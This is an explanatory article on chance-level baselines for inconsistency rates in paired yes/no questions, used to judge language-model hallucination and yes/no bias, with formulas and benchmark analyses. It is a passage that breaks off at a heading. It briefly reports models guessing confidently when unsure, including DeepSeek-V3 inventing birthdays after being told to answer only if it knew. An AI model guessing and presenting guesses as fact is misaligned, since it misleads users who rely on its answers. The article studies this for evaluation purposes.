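# Chance-level baselines for inconsistency rates in paired yes/no questions, and what they mean for judging hallucination

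## What an inconsistency rate is and why it needs a comparison

An inconsistency rate is the share of paired questions on which a language model's two answers contradict each other. To measure it, evaluators write pairs of yes/no questions whose true answers constrain each other, ask the model each question separately, and compare the answers. Researchers use the rate to test logical reasoning and as a sign of hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. The rate is hard to interpret because even a responder with no knowledge would contradict itself some of the time, and how often depends on the questions.

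The questions "Is the Ajay River south of the Salar de Arizaro?" and "Is the Salar de Arizaro south of the Ajay River?" have opposite answers. The river is in India, in the northern hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the southern, so the correct answers are no and yes. Answering yes to both is inconsistent because two places can't each be south of the other. Answering no to both is also inconsistent, since one of them must be further south. A model that answers yes to one and no to the other is consistent, even if it has the places the wrong way round. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), the source of this pair, reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly answered no to both.

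Reversing the two places produces an opposite pair. Evaluators also use pairs with other constraints, and the constraint settles which answers clash.

| Kind of pair | Constraint | Example | Contradictory answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposite | Exactly one true answer is yes | Is the Ajay south of the Salar? Is the Salar south of the Ajay? | yes-yes, no-no |
| Equivalent | Both questions have the same true answer | Is the Ajay south of the Salar? Is the Salar north of the Ajay? | yes-no, no-yes |
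| Implication | Yes to the first requires yes to the second | Does the Ajay flow through West Bengal? Does the Ajay flow through India? | yes-no |
| Exclusive | Both answers cannot be yes, but both may be no | Does the Salar lie wholly in Chile? Does the Salar lie wholly in Bolivia? | yes-yes |

Answering no and then yes to the implication pair is consistent, since many Indian rivers never flow through West Bengal. Answering no to both questions in the exclusive pair is correct.

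The inconsistency rate should be reported with the yes-rate and paired accuracy. The yes-rate is the share of individual questions that the model answers with yes. If half of the true answers are yes, a yes-rate far from 50% suggests a yes/no bias, a tendency to give one answer regardless of the question's content. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which both answers are correct. Unlike the inconsistency rate, it requires an answer key.

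Researchers use the word "hallucination" loosely. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to limit the term to confident errors and exclude any answer in which the model expresses doubt. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, and 4 said they had done so in their own work.

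An answer such as "I don't know" is an abstention, and two models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they abstain. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported 22% accuracy for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for the older o4-mini. The newer model abstained on 52% of the questions and answered 26% incorrectly, while the older one abstained on 1% and answered 75% incorrectly. A test that accepts only yes or no removes the option to abstain, so some of the answers will be guesses that the model might otherwise have withheld.

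### Why evaluators ask in pairs

The main advantage of paired questions is that an evaluator can detect an error without knowing the correct answers. If a model says yes to both questions about the river and the salt flat, at least one answer is false. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) built a testing method on this idea for tasks where people cannot check individual answers. In one of their examples, a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. It must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, or one of the two forecasts is wrong whatever the results.

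The same reasoning applies to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level. If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who is winning. Yet doing so changed the engine's evaluation by more than 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 6.1% of 200,000 such positions. A human judge would have struggled to find fault with any of those evaluations viewed in isolation.

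A contradiction does not show which answer is false. Agreement does not prove that the answers are true either, because a model can repeat the same falsehood under every phrasing (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026, *Rethinking Hallucinations*).

Pairs also reveal when a model always says yes. Such a model scores 50% on a balanced set of single questions, which can be mistaken for weak ability. When the same questions are arranged in pairs with opposite answers, it gets exactly one right in each pair, so it scores zero when credit requires both. *DecisionPivot* (2026), a benchmark for decision models in language-model systems, includes this case.

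This works only for certain kinds of pairs. If the two questions are equivalent, a model that always says yes never contradicts itself, so its inconsistency rate is 0%. *Hob-VL* (Wang, Anand and Narang, 2026) reports a model that came close to this. In its test, models were shown a picture and asked whether a logical combination of ten statements about it held, then asked again with the combination rewritten in an equivalent form. With its reasoning mode off, GLM-4.6V-FlashX said yes to 98.6% of the questions phrased in ordinary language. It contradicted itself on 1.67% of pairs. Its accuracy was 50.37%, on a test where half the correct answers are yes.

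Turning on the reasoning mode raised the same model's accuracy on the questions in symbolic notation from 48.58% to 63.50%, but also raised its inconsistency rate from 18.90% to 36.47%. Ranking the two settings by inconsistency alone would therefore favor the less accurate one.

Such leanings are common, though seldom so extreme. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 prompts asking what follows from sentences with words like "probably" and "might". Most of the models favored either yes or no regardless of the logic. An average could hide that preference, so the study scored each model by its accuracy on questions whose right answer is yes or on those whose right answer is no, whichever was lower. A model that always says yes scores zero. Only 9 of the 29 beat random chance, though most of those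 tested were open-weight models and few were frontier systems. The yes/no format itself contributes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that rewording questions as yes/no questions significantly changed models' answers in English, German and Polish.

### What a rate of 40% could mean

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model contradicts itself on 40% of pairs, and adds nothing else.

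If the two questions in each pair have opposite correct answers, a 40% inconsistency rate is slightly better than chance, because coin-flipping would produce contradictions on half the pairs. A model could reach 40% by answering one pair in five correctly and guessing at random on the rest.

If the pairs are exclusive, a 40% inconsistency rate is worse than coin-flipping, because only a double yes counts as a contradiction and random 50/50 answers would produce one in a quarter of pairs. A bias towards yes would be the likely explanation. A responder that ignored the questions and said yes at random 63% of the time would say yes twice on about 40% of pairs, since 0.63 × 0.63 is roughly 0.40.

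An inconsistency rate can also come from a model that does not answer randomly. Suppose 40% of the pairs in a test are opposite and 60% are equivalent. A model that always answers yes contradicts itself on every opposite pair and on none of the equivalent ones, so its rate is 40%. If 70% of the pairs were opposite, the same model's rate would be 70%.

Published results can be similarly hard to interpret. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) tested models on 350 families of questions, each made up of a base question and four logical reformulations. GPT-5.4-mini, without extended reasoning, answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but passed only 60.3% of the families. It therefore failed 39.7% of them, but Gu and Chen give no chance baseline for comparison.

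In this case, comparing the result with a chance baseline would have made the model look better. A family passes only if all five answers are right, and the model could choose between yes, no and "cannot be determined", so random answers would fail more than 99% of families. Even a model that answered 90% of questions correctly, with independent errors, would fail about 41% of them. GPT-5.4-mini's errors were not independent. It got both the base question and its rewording right in 98.7% of cases when the rewording was in the passive voice, but in 72.4% when it was a contrapositive, which turns "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P". A failed family also doesn't necessarily contain a contradiction, because five answers that agree perfectly but are all wrong count as a failure.

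### The responder that ignores the facts

Interpreting the 40% requires a chance-level baseline, which is the inconsistency rate expected on the same pairs from a responder whose answers do not depend on the facts. The simplest such responder flips a fair coin for each question, so it answers yes half the time on average. A biased guesser's answers do not depend on the facts either, but it answers yes at a rate other than 50%. The always-yes model is the extreme case of a biased guesser.

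A model's inconsistency rate may differ from a fair coin's only because the model favours one answer. Comparing the model with a biased guesser that has the same yes-rate rules out that explanation, so it is the fairer test for a model that strongly favours yes or no.

Guessing is also a realistic comparison for models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and evaluation reward models for guessing when they are unsure. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They note that researchers already use inconsistent answers to related questions to detect hallucinations. Inconsistency can reveal guessing about a birthday because there are 365 possible answers, so two independent guesses will seldom match. Two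 guesses at a yes/no question often match by chance, so much of the guessing produces no contradiction. This is why a yes/no inconsistency rate needs a baseline more than most measures do.

Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, compared consistency with chance on questions that have many possible answers. They gave three OpenAI models, all now obsolete, integer sequences that more than one rule could have produced. For example, 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 under one rule and with 15 under another. They asked each model for the next number, asked it separately for the rule, and checked whether the rule generated the number. The two answers matched 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, 75% for gpt-3.5-turbo and 82% for gpt-4. If each model had picked at random among valid answers, given its accuracy on such tasks, the expected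 rates would have been 8.5%, 10% and 15%. The number of possible answers matters a great deal in judging these results. Agreement of 67% is impressive when chance gives 8.5%, but it would be modest on equivalent yes/no pairs, where random answers agree half the time.

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a set of yes/no questions about images, counts a model as inconsistent on an image if it answers some but not all of the questions about that image correctly. Random answers were inconsistent on 57.5% of images. GPT-4V was clearly better than chance, at 38.2%, and InstructBLIP was worse, at 68.5%. LLaVA-1.5 also beat chance, at 45.4%, but it answered yes 26 percentage points more often than yes was correct. Random answers don't have this bias, so it is hard to tell how much of LLaVA-1.5's margin over chance reflects the content of the images.

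Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the biased guesser instead. They gave six GPT and Qwen models a chain of comparisons such as "Amy is in front of Bob", asked about the two ends of the chain, and asked again after rewording the comparisons without changing the answer. Some biases toward one answer were large. When the comparisons used "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 answered yes to 78% of the prompts in their original wording, although half of the true answers were no. Jiang and Zhai then compared each model's agreement across the two wordings with that of a guesser with the same yes-rate. Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers on 75.3% of the front-and-behind pairs at one chain length, but its corrected score averaged over all lengths was 0.00, no better than the guesser's.

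## How often random answers contradict each other

A responder that flips a fair coin for each of two yes/no questions is equally likely to answer yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. Its inconsistency rate is therefore the number of these combinations that break the pair's constraint, divided by four. Opposite and equivalent pairs each have two such combinations, so random answers contradict each other 50% of the time. Implication and exclusive pairs each have one, so their baseline is 25%.

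An evaluator can calculate this baseline without knowing the true answers. If a test mixes several kinds of pairs, its baseline is the average over all the pairs. On a test with 60 opposite pairs and 40 implication pairs, coin-flipping would produce about 30 contradictions on the opposite pairs and 10 on the implication pairs, so the chance-level inconsistency rate is 40%.

A model may also answer one question correctly and the other at random. On an opposite or equivalent pair, this produces as many contradictions as answering both at random, because the random answer conflicts with the correct one half the time. On an implication pair, it can produce more. Suppose a model correctly answers that the Ajay River flows through West Bengal but answers at random when asked whether it flows through India. Its answers will contradict each other 50% of the time, twice as often as if both were random.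 So a rate at or above the baseline does not prove that a model is answering both questions at random.

### Sets of three or more questions

Some constraints only appear across three or more questions. With k yes/no questions, there are 2^k possible answer patterns, and coin-flipping makes them all equally likely. If m of them are consistent, the baseline is 1 − m/2^k. For pairs, k is 2 and m is 2 or 3, which gives the 50% and 25% above.

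Three yes/no questions can be asked about two line segments: is the left one longer than the right one, is it shorter, and are they equal? The correct answer is yes to exactly one of them, so only three of the eight possible answer patterns are consistent (yes-no-no, no-yes-no and no-no-yes), and the baseline inconsistency rate is 62.5%. Any two of these questions form an exclusive pair, but an evaluator who checked only the pairs would miss the inconsistent pattern no-no-no, because no two of its answers contradict each other.

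Three answers can be inconsistent even when no two of them contradict each other. Suppose a model is asked about three events with different dates: whether A came before B, whether B came before C, and whether C came before A. There are eight possible patterns of answers. Six match the six possible orders of the events, and the other two, yes-yes-yes and no-no-no, would put the events in a circle. The baseline is therefore 25%.

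| Pair or set | Consistent patterns | Inconsistency rate from coin-flipping | Chance of getting every answer right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposite pair | 2 of 4 | 50% | 25% |
| Equivalent pair | 2 of 4 | 50% | 25% |
| Implication pair | 3 of 4 | 25% | 25% |
| Exclusive pair | 3 of 4 | 25% | 25% |
| Longer, shorter, equal | 3 of 8 | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Order of three items | 6 of 8 | 25% | 12.5% |
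| Order of four items | 24 of 64 | 62.5% | 1.6% |

The baseline for ordering questions rises quickly with the number of items. Five items need ten questions, one for each pair, and random answers contradict each other 88% of the time. With 20 items and 190 questions, random answers would almost never produce a consistent order. A good model could also fail the whole set because of one wrong answer, so a pass/fail score is not much use at this size.

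In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to compare items such as historical figures by date of birth. They asked about each pair in both orders, that is, whether A was before or after B and whether B was before or after A. They then ranked the items to approximately fit the answers, and divided the number of answers that contradicted the ranking by the number of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.05% on 20 recent figures, which is two contradicting answers. DeepSeek-V2-16B scored 83.73% on 20 older figures.

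Lin and colleagues give no score for random answers, but it can be roughly estimated. A model that always chose "before" would score 100%, since it would put A before B and B before A, and one of those arrows points backwards in any ranking. Coin-flipping would give opposing arrows on half of the pairs, which alone contributes 50%. Some of the other arrows would also point backwards, because no ranking fits them all. For 20 items, the total would be about 65% to 85%, depending on whether two identical arrows count once or twice. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored 60% to 67% on the three sets of dates, was therefore little better than random, if at all. GPT-4o scored 1% to 14% on the same sets, far below what coin-flipping would produce.

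### Consistency scores for questions about images

HallusionBench, by Guan and colleagues, counts a model as inconsistent when some but not all of its answers about an image are correct, so a model that gets every answer wrong counts as consistent. This definition changes the chance-level baseline.

This rule does not always match logical consistency. Suppose the left segment is longer, so the correct answers to the three questions about length are yes-no-no. The answers no-yes-no imply that the left segment is shorter. That is false but coherent, yet the rule counts the answers as inconsistent because one of them (that the segments are not equal) is right. The answers no-yes-yes imply that the left segment is both shorter than the other and equal to it, which is impossible, but the rule counts them as consistent because all three are wrong.

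When only two of the eight possible patterns count as consistent, random answers to three questions are inconsistent 75% of the time instead of 62.5%. The rate is 50% for two questions and 87.5% for four, and an image with a single question can never count as inconsistent. HallusionBench averages 3.26 questions per image, but the number varies, which is probably why its random answers were inconsistent on only 57.5% of images.

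The 57.5% figure is approximate. Random guessing should get every question about an image wrong as often as it gets every question right, but the random answers were all wrong on 24.3% of images and all right on 18.2%. Their accuracy on single questions was 46.0% rather than the expected 50%. This suggests that the figures come from one random run, so small differences from them mean little. Gemini Pro Vision (56.9%) and MiniGPT-4 (57.8%) are indistinguishable from chance on this measure.

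Seven of the 15 models, all of them long superseded, were inconsistent more often than the random answers. A lower inconsistency rate did not always mean better performance. Qwen-VL was inconsistent on 50.3% of images, but it answered every question correctly on only 6.7% and every question incorrectly on 43.1%. The model mPLUG-Owl-v2 was inconsistent on more images, 58.1%, but answered every question correctly three times as often.

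A consistency score on implication pairs can look high even when it is no better than chance. Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman (2023), in *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency*, scored models by the share of implications they did not violate. In their tests, both statements in an implication are true of the image. For example, if a horse is white, it is not brown. A model violates this implication if it correctly says the horse is white but also says it is brown. Coin-flipping does this a quarter of the time on yes/no questions, so it would score 75% for consistency.

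A model called LXMERT scored 76.2%, and training it to avoid contradictions raised this to 78.8%. Both scores are only slightly above the 75% expected from coin-flipping. Another model, BAN, scored below that baseline, at 69.5%, although it answered 67.1% of questions correctly. Partial knowledge could explain this. If a model correctly answered 80% of the questions that imply something and 60% of the questions about what they imply, with independent errors, it would violate 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of the implications and score 68%. Some of the apparent violations may also be labeling errors, because a language model inferred most of the implications and was 79% accurate on examples labeled by people.

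Tascon-Morales and colleagues also tried removing contradictions after the model had answered. When they reversed LXMERT's answer to the second question in each contradictory pair, consistency rose to 87.6%, but accuracy fell from 75.1% to 65.8% because the reversed answer had often been correct. Their training method raised both measures on a medical dataset of retinal images, with consistency going from 90.0% to 95.8% and accuracy from 81.2% to 83.6%.

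### What happens when a model abstains

The baselines so far assume that a model answers every question. If it withholds each answer independently with probability u, it will answer both questions in a fraction (1 − u)^2 of the pairs. The other pairs cannot contain a contradiction, so the inconsistency rate over all pairs is multiplied by (1 − u)^2.

Abstaining can greatly lower the inconsistency rate of a model that answers at random. If such a model abstained on 52% of questions, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA, it would answer both questions in 23% of opposite pairs and contradict itself in half of those. Its inconsistency rate over all pairs would be 11.5%, far below the usual baseline of 50%.

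Dividing the contradictions by the number of fully answered pairs brings the rate back to 50%. Evaluators should therefore say which pairs they divided by and report coverage, the share of pairs in which the model answered both questions. They need to count coverage directly because real abstentions are seldom independent. A model that has no information about the Ajay River, for example, will probably decline both questions about it. If a model with a 52% abstention rate always declined both questions or neither, its coverage would be 48%, rather than the 23% expected if its abstentions were independent.

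Abstention also changes which pairs remain. If a model declines the questions that are hard for it, a low inconsistency rate on the rest is a real achievement, but only on the easier pairs. The coverage figure shows how many pairs remain.

Published measures differ in how they treat invalid or uncertain answers. Jiang and Zhai calculate agreement only over pairs with two valid answers, but count invalid answers as wrong when calculating accuracy on single questions. HallusionBench counts an uncertain answer to a question about an image as wrong. A model that answered two of the three questions about line segments correctly and said it was unsure about the third would therefore count as inconsistent, even though it had not contradicted itself. If it were unsure about all three, it would count as consistent, because all three answers would be wrong.

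### Paired accuracy

The coin-flip baseline for paired accuracy is 25% for every kind of pair, because each answer has a 50% chance of being right and both must be right.

For opposite and equivalent pairs, a contradiction means that exactly one answer is right. Average accuracy therefore equals paired accuracy plus half the inconsistency rate, as Jiang and Zhai show for their reworded questions. Coin-flipping gets both answers right on 25% of pairs and exactly one right on 50%, so its average accuracy is 50%. On the remaining 25%, the two answers are consistent with each other but both wrong.

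Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how often a model contradicts itself. A model with 70% accuracy could have an inconsistency rate anywhere from 0% to 60%, with paired accuracy falling from 70% to 40% across that range. For example, on questions about who is in front of whom, GPT-5-mini was 70.0% accurate with the original wording and 72.0% accurate with the new wording. Yet it answered both versions correctly in only 54.6% of pairs and contradicted itself in 32.9%. Accuracy barely changed because the rewording turned 278 correct answers into wrong ones and 314 wrong answers into correct ones.

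On the same questions, GPT-4.1 contradicted itself in 12.1% of pairs and had a paired accuracy of 85.4%. Qwen3.5-9B contradicted itself in 42.7% of pairs and had a paired accuracy of 33.2%, not far from the 50% and 25% expected from coin-flipping.

The inconsistency rate can also fall because a model gives wrong but consistent answers to more pairs. In a harder test with 2,048 names, GPT-5.4 contradicted itself in 39.5% of pairs with no reasoning and in 17.5% with low reasoning effort. Its average accuracy dropped from 67% to 59%. Assuming nearly all answers were valid, its paired accuracy rose only from about 48% to 50%, while consistent errors rose from about 13% of pairs to 33%.

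In implication and exclusive pairs, random answers are both right 25% of the time and contradict each other another 25% of the time. In the remaining half, the answers are compatible but at least one is false. A low inconsistency rate is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy on these pairs than on opposite or equivalent ones.

*NaturalBench* (2024), a test for models that process images, extends paired accuracy to groups of four answers. Each group combines two images with two questions, and the correct answer changes if either the image or the question is switched. A model earns credit for a question if it answers correctly for both images, for an image if it answers both questions correctly, and for the group if all four answers are right. On the yes/no groups, coin-flipping would score 25% for questions, 25% for images and 6.25% for groups.

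A model that gives the same answer every time scores zero on all three measures. But a model that ignores the images and always says yes to one question and no to the other gets both answers right for one of the two images. Its image score is 50%, twice the coin-flip baseline, while its question and group scores are zero, so the group score is the safest of the three. GPT-3.5, given the questions without the images, did not beat chance on that score even after training on half of the benchmark.

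### Questions with more than two options

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined paired accuracy with multiple-choice questions in *FINER* because they considered plain yes/no answers too vulnerable to bias. Their benchmark tests whether models detect a false detail in a question about an image. One question in a pair might ask whether a cat and a door frame are visible, when both are. The other might ask about a cat and a pillar, when there is no pillar. Each question has one "yes" option, which repeats the items in the question, and four "no" options, which each list a different combination of items supposedly visible instead.

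Answering yes to both questions is an error but not a contradiction, since an image could contain a cat, a door frame and a pillar. Paired accuracy counts this error, which a check for contradictions alone would miss.

The results table gives a random-guess baseline of 4%, which is the chance of picking the right option out of five twice in a row. In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues describe a guessing strategy that scores higher. It chooses yes or no with equal probability and, if it chooses no, picks one of the four no options at random. This strategy is right half the time on the question with no false detail and one time in eight on the question with the false detail, so its paired accuracy is 0.5 × 0.125, or 6.25%.

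Both baselines come from the same formula. If a guesser picks the yes option with probability y and otherwise picks a no option at random, its paired accuracy is y(1 − y)/4. With uniform guessing, y is 0.2 and paired accuracy is 4%. The maximum is 6.25%, when y is 0.5.

The appendix applies the 6.25% figure to questions about objects, attributes and relations, but the figure also fits the benchmark's "what" questions. One of these might ask what a dog with brown fur is standing under, with four options that name an object and a fifth that corrects the description of the dog. In each pair, the right answer is an object for one question and the correction for the other. A guesser that chose the correction half the time and otherwise picked an object at random would therefore also score 6.25%.

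The choice of baseline matters mainly for weak models. LRV-V2 scored between 5.4% and 6.8% on the six sets of object, attribute and relation questions, which is above a 4% baseline but about what the better guesser would achieve. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 77.8% on one set of relation questions, and people scored at least 90% on small samples from every set, far above either baseline.

A few models scored below both baselines. On the same relation questions, LLaVA-RLHF scored 1.1%, RLHF-V 1.6% and OPA-DPO 2.2%, although their developers had trained all three specifically to reduce hallucinations. The set has 2,140 pairs, so uniform guessing would get about 86 right, compared with about 24 for LLaVA-RLHF. A strong preference for answering yes could explain this shortfall, which is too large to come from random answering.

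InternVL3.5-14B showed a preference of this kind in a separate yes/no test. Each question contained one false detail, so the right answer was always no, and coin-flipping would have scored 50%. On one set of images, the model's accuracy fell from about 80% when the question named a single object to about 20% when the question surrounded the false detail with several true ones.

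## How a preference for yes or no changes the baseline

For a model that prefers one answer, the fairer comparison is the biased guesser, which says yes with the same probability p to every question. It therefore answers yes-yes on p^2 of pairs, no-no on (1 − p)^2, yes-no on p(1 − p) and no-yes on another p(1 − p). Adding up the combinations that break each constraint gives its inconsistency rate:

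- Opposite pairs: p^2 + (1 − p)^2, which equals 1 − 2p(1 − p)
- Equivalent pairs: 2p(1 − p)
- Implication pairs: p(1 − p)
- Exclusive pairs: p^2

| Yes-rate of the guesser | Opposite | Equivalent | Implication | Exclusive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 82% | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| 30% | 58% | 42% | 21% | 9% |
| 50% (fair coin) | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 70% | 58% | 42% | 21% | 49% |
| 90% | 82% | 18% | 9% | 81% |
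| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The guesser's inconsistency rates for opposite and equivalent pairs always add up to 100%, so a preference for yes or no raises one by as much as it lowers the other. At a yes-rate of 70%, the guesser contradicts itself on 58% of opposite pairs and 42% of equivalent pairs. A model with the same yes-rate that contradicts itself on 50% of pairs is therefore 8 points better than the guesser if the pairs are opposite, and 8 points worse if they are equivalent.

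A low inconsistency rate can mean little when a model almost always answers yes. In the Hob-VL test, GLM-4.6V-FlashX answered yes to 98.6% of the ordinary-language questions. A guesser with that yes-rate would contradict itself on 2 × 0.986 × 0.014, or about 2.8%, of equivalent pairs. The model's inconsistency rate was 1.67%, only about one point lower.

A mild preference for yes or no hardly changes the baseline for opposite and equivalent pairs. The formula for opposite pairs can be written as 1/2 + (2p − 1)^2/2, and the squared term is small when p is near 1/2. A yes-rate of 60% raises the baseline for these pairs from 50% to only 52%. On exclusive pairs, the same yes-rate raises it from 25% to 36%, and a yes-rate of 40% lowers it to 16%. An evaluator who uses exclusive pairs therefore needs to know the yes-rate quite precisely.

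An unbiased model can have a yes-rate away from 50%. In an exclusive pair, at most one true answer is yes, so a perfect model might say yes to a third of the questions. In opposite pairs, exactly half of the true answers are yes, so any departure from 50% beyond sampling noise means that the model gives one answer too often. The evaluator can see this without an answer key.

### Balancing opposite and equivalent pairs

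If half the pairs in a test are opposite and half are equivalent, the biased guesser's inconsistency rate is the average of 1 − 2p(1 − p) and 2p(1 − p), which is 50% for any p. A model that always says yes therefore has the same inconsistency rate as one that answers by coin flip.

Building such a test takes little extra work. An evaluator who already asks "Is the Ajay south of the Salar?" and "Is the Salar south of the Ajay?" can add "Is the Salar north of the Ajay?", which forms an equivalent pair with the first question.

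The mix has to be even. If 60% of the pairs are opposite, a guesser with a yes-rate of 90% contradicts itself on 56% of all pairs. An even mix of implication and exclusive pairs doesn't help, because its baseline is p/2, which rises in proportion to the yes-rate p.

The yes-rate also has to be the same for every wording. A guesser might say yes to 90% of questions containing "north" and 10% of questions containing "south". On a test with equal numbers of each, its overall yes-rate would be 50%. But it would contradict itself on 82% of both the equivalent pairs that join a "north" question to a "south" one and the opposite pairs that use the same word twice. Comparing yes-rates across wordings would reveal this difference.

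Even in a balanced test, the two kinds of pairs are worth reporting separately. For a biased guesser with yes-rate p, the inconsistency rate is higher on opposite pairs than on equivalent pairs by (2p − 1)^2. At a yes-rate of 90%, the gap is 64 percentage points, which the average of 50% would hide.

### How much of the rate is net bias

On opposite pairs, an evaluator can work out how many of the contradictions come from one answer outnumbering the other. Each yes-yes pair contains two yes answers, and each consistent pair contains one. The yes-rate is therefore

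p = (yes-yes share) + (1 − yes-yes share − no-no share)/2,

and rearranging this gives

(yes-yes share) − (no-no share) = 2p − 1.

The inconsistency rate D is the sum of the same two shares. The sum of two numbers equals the difference between them plus twice the smaller one, so

D = |2p − 1| + 2 × min(yes-yes share, no-no share).

For any model that answers every question, the net bias is |2p − 1|, where p is the share of answers that are yes. This equals the difference between the shares of yes-yes and no-no pairs, whether or not the model's answers are independent. The remaining inconsistent pairs are split equally between yes-yes and no-no.

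A model that answers yes-yes on 30% of pairs and no-no on 5% has an inconsistency rate of 35%, of which 25 points are net bias and 10 points are the remainder. Its yes-rate is 62.5%. A biased guesser with that yes-rate would answer yes-yes on about 39% of pairs and no-no on about 14%, for an inconsistency rate of 53%. The guesser's net bias is also 25 points because its yes-rate is the same, so the model's lower inconsistency rate comes entirely from its smaller remainder, 10 points instead of 28.

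The net bias also sets a minimum inconsistency rate. A model that answers yes to 62.5% of the questions in opposite pairs must be inconsistent on at least 25% of the pairs, regardless of its knowledge.

However, the net bias can overstate how many contradictions would disappear if the model had no preference. Suppose a model knows the answers to half the pairs and says yes to everything else. Its inconsistency rate is 50%, all of it net bias. If it guessed at random on the unfamiliar pairs instead, its rate would fall only to 25%, because it still wouldn't know the answers and would contradict itself on half of those pairs by chance.

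Psychologists found the same problem in people long ago. Some people answer the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire of true/false statements, without regard to what the statements mean. *Interpretation of MMPI-2 Validity Scales* (University of Minnesota Press, 2015), a set of training slides from the test's publisher, describes the Variable Response Inconsistency scale (VRIN) for random answers and a separate True Response Inconsistency scale (TRIN) for people who mostly mark "true" or mostly mark "false".

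According to Pitta (2016), in *Psychometric Functioning of The MMPI-A Restructured Form*, the adolescent version of VRIN uses 50 pairs of statements, some similar in content and some opposite, and adds a point for each pair answered inconsistently. TRIN uses 24 pairs, all opposite. It adds points for answering "true" to both statements and subtracts points for answering "false" to both, so the score amounts to the yes-yes share minus the no-no share. A random responder produces both kinds of contradiction, and they largely cancel out, which is why Temple (2018), in *True Response Inconsistency Scale (TRIN, MMPI)*, warns that TRIN does not measure inconsistency as such.

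The two scales are nearly uncorrelated. Pitta cites results from an earlier questionnaire with scales of the same design, in which TRIN detected 97% to 99% of the people who gave fixed answers but did not detect inconsistency. In the same results, VRIN detected almost half of the inconsistent responders but was poor at detecting the fixed ones. A language model's inconsistency rate is closer to VRIN, so an evaluator who reports only that rate lacks a measure like TRIN.

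### Which answer models prefer

The best-known evidence of a preference for "no" comes from moral questions. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people in a series of dilemmas. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the finding with a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model gives no usable advice if it answers "no" both when asked whether you leave the call to help and when asked whether you stay on the call rather than help.

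In everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, the gap between yes and no answers averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5). If the questions formed exact opposite pairs, a model with a 33.7-point gap would contradict itself on at least 33.7% of the pairs.

Cheung and colleagues also found that models favor inaction more strongly than people do. This separate bias doesn't cause contradictions. A model that always preferred to stay on the call would say no to leaving and yes to staying, which is consistent.

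Training is a likely source of both biases. Dolan (2025) recounts in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the last of the four studies compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot showed strong biases towards inaction and towards "no", but the version without such tuning and one tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. The comparison covers only one family of models.

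Braun also reports a bias towards "no" in classification tasks drawn from legal texts. Five models first chose between two options, such as "valid" and "void". They then answered the same question in yes/no form, and again as "do you agree" and "do you disagree". In English, GPT-4o chose the second option 37% of the time in the neutral version, but answered "no" 63% of the time when "no" meant the same thing. All five models shifted in this direction.

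Braun concludes that the models favor "no" even when it signals agreement, but the counts for the "disagree" questions don't support this. GPT-4o answered no to 43% of them, which Braun counts as an increase over the 37% of the time it had chosen the second option. But a no to "do you disagree" corresponds to the first option, which GPT-4o had chosen 63% of the time. For all five models, "no" was less common than the matching option had been.

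The "agree" and "disagree" questions form opposite pairs, so the net bias is how far their combined yes-rate is from 50%. In English, the rate is 49% for GPT-4o, which shows essentially no net preference, and 60% to 65% for the other four models, which favor yes. Llama-3.3-70B, at 65%, must have contradicted itself on at least 30% of these pairs. The combined yes-rates range from 53% to 81% in Polish and from 43% to 67% in German.

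The shift towards "no" on the plain yes/no questions is real, but it may partly reflect a preference for the option listed first, because the neutral version always listed the same option first. Braun's data are good evidence that wording changes answers, but much weaker evidence that models generally prefer "no".

The preference also appears outside moral and legal questions. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and found that response biases were common. The paper's correction, which uses the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer, depended heavily on the model, the dataset and the prompt format. A yes-rate from one test therefore doesn't reliably predict the baseline on another.

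### The word, its position and the verdict

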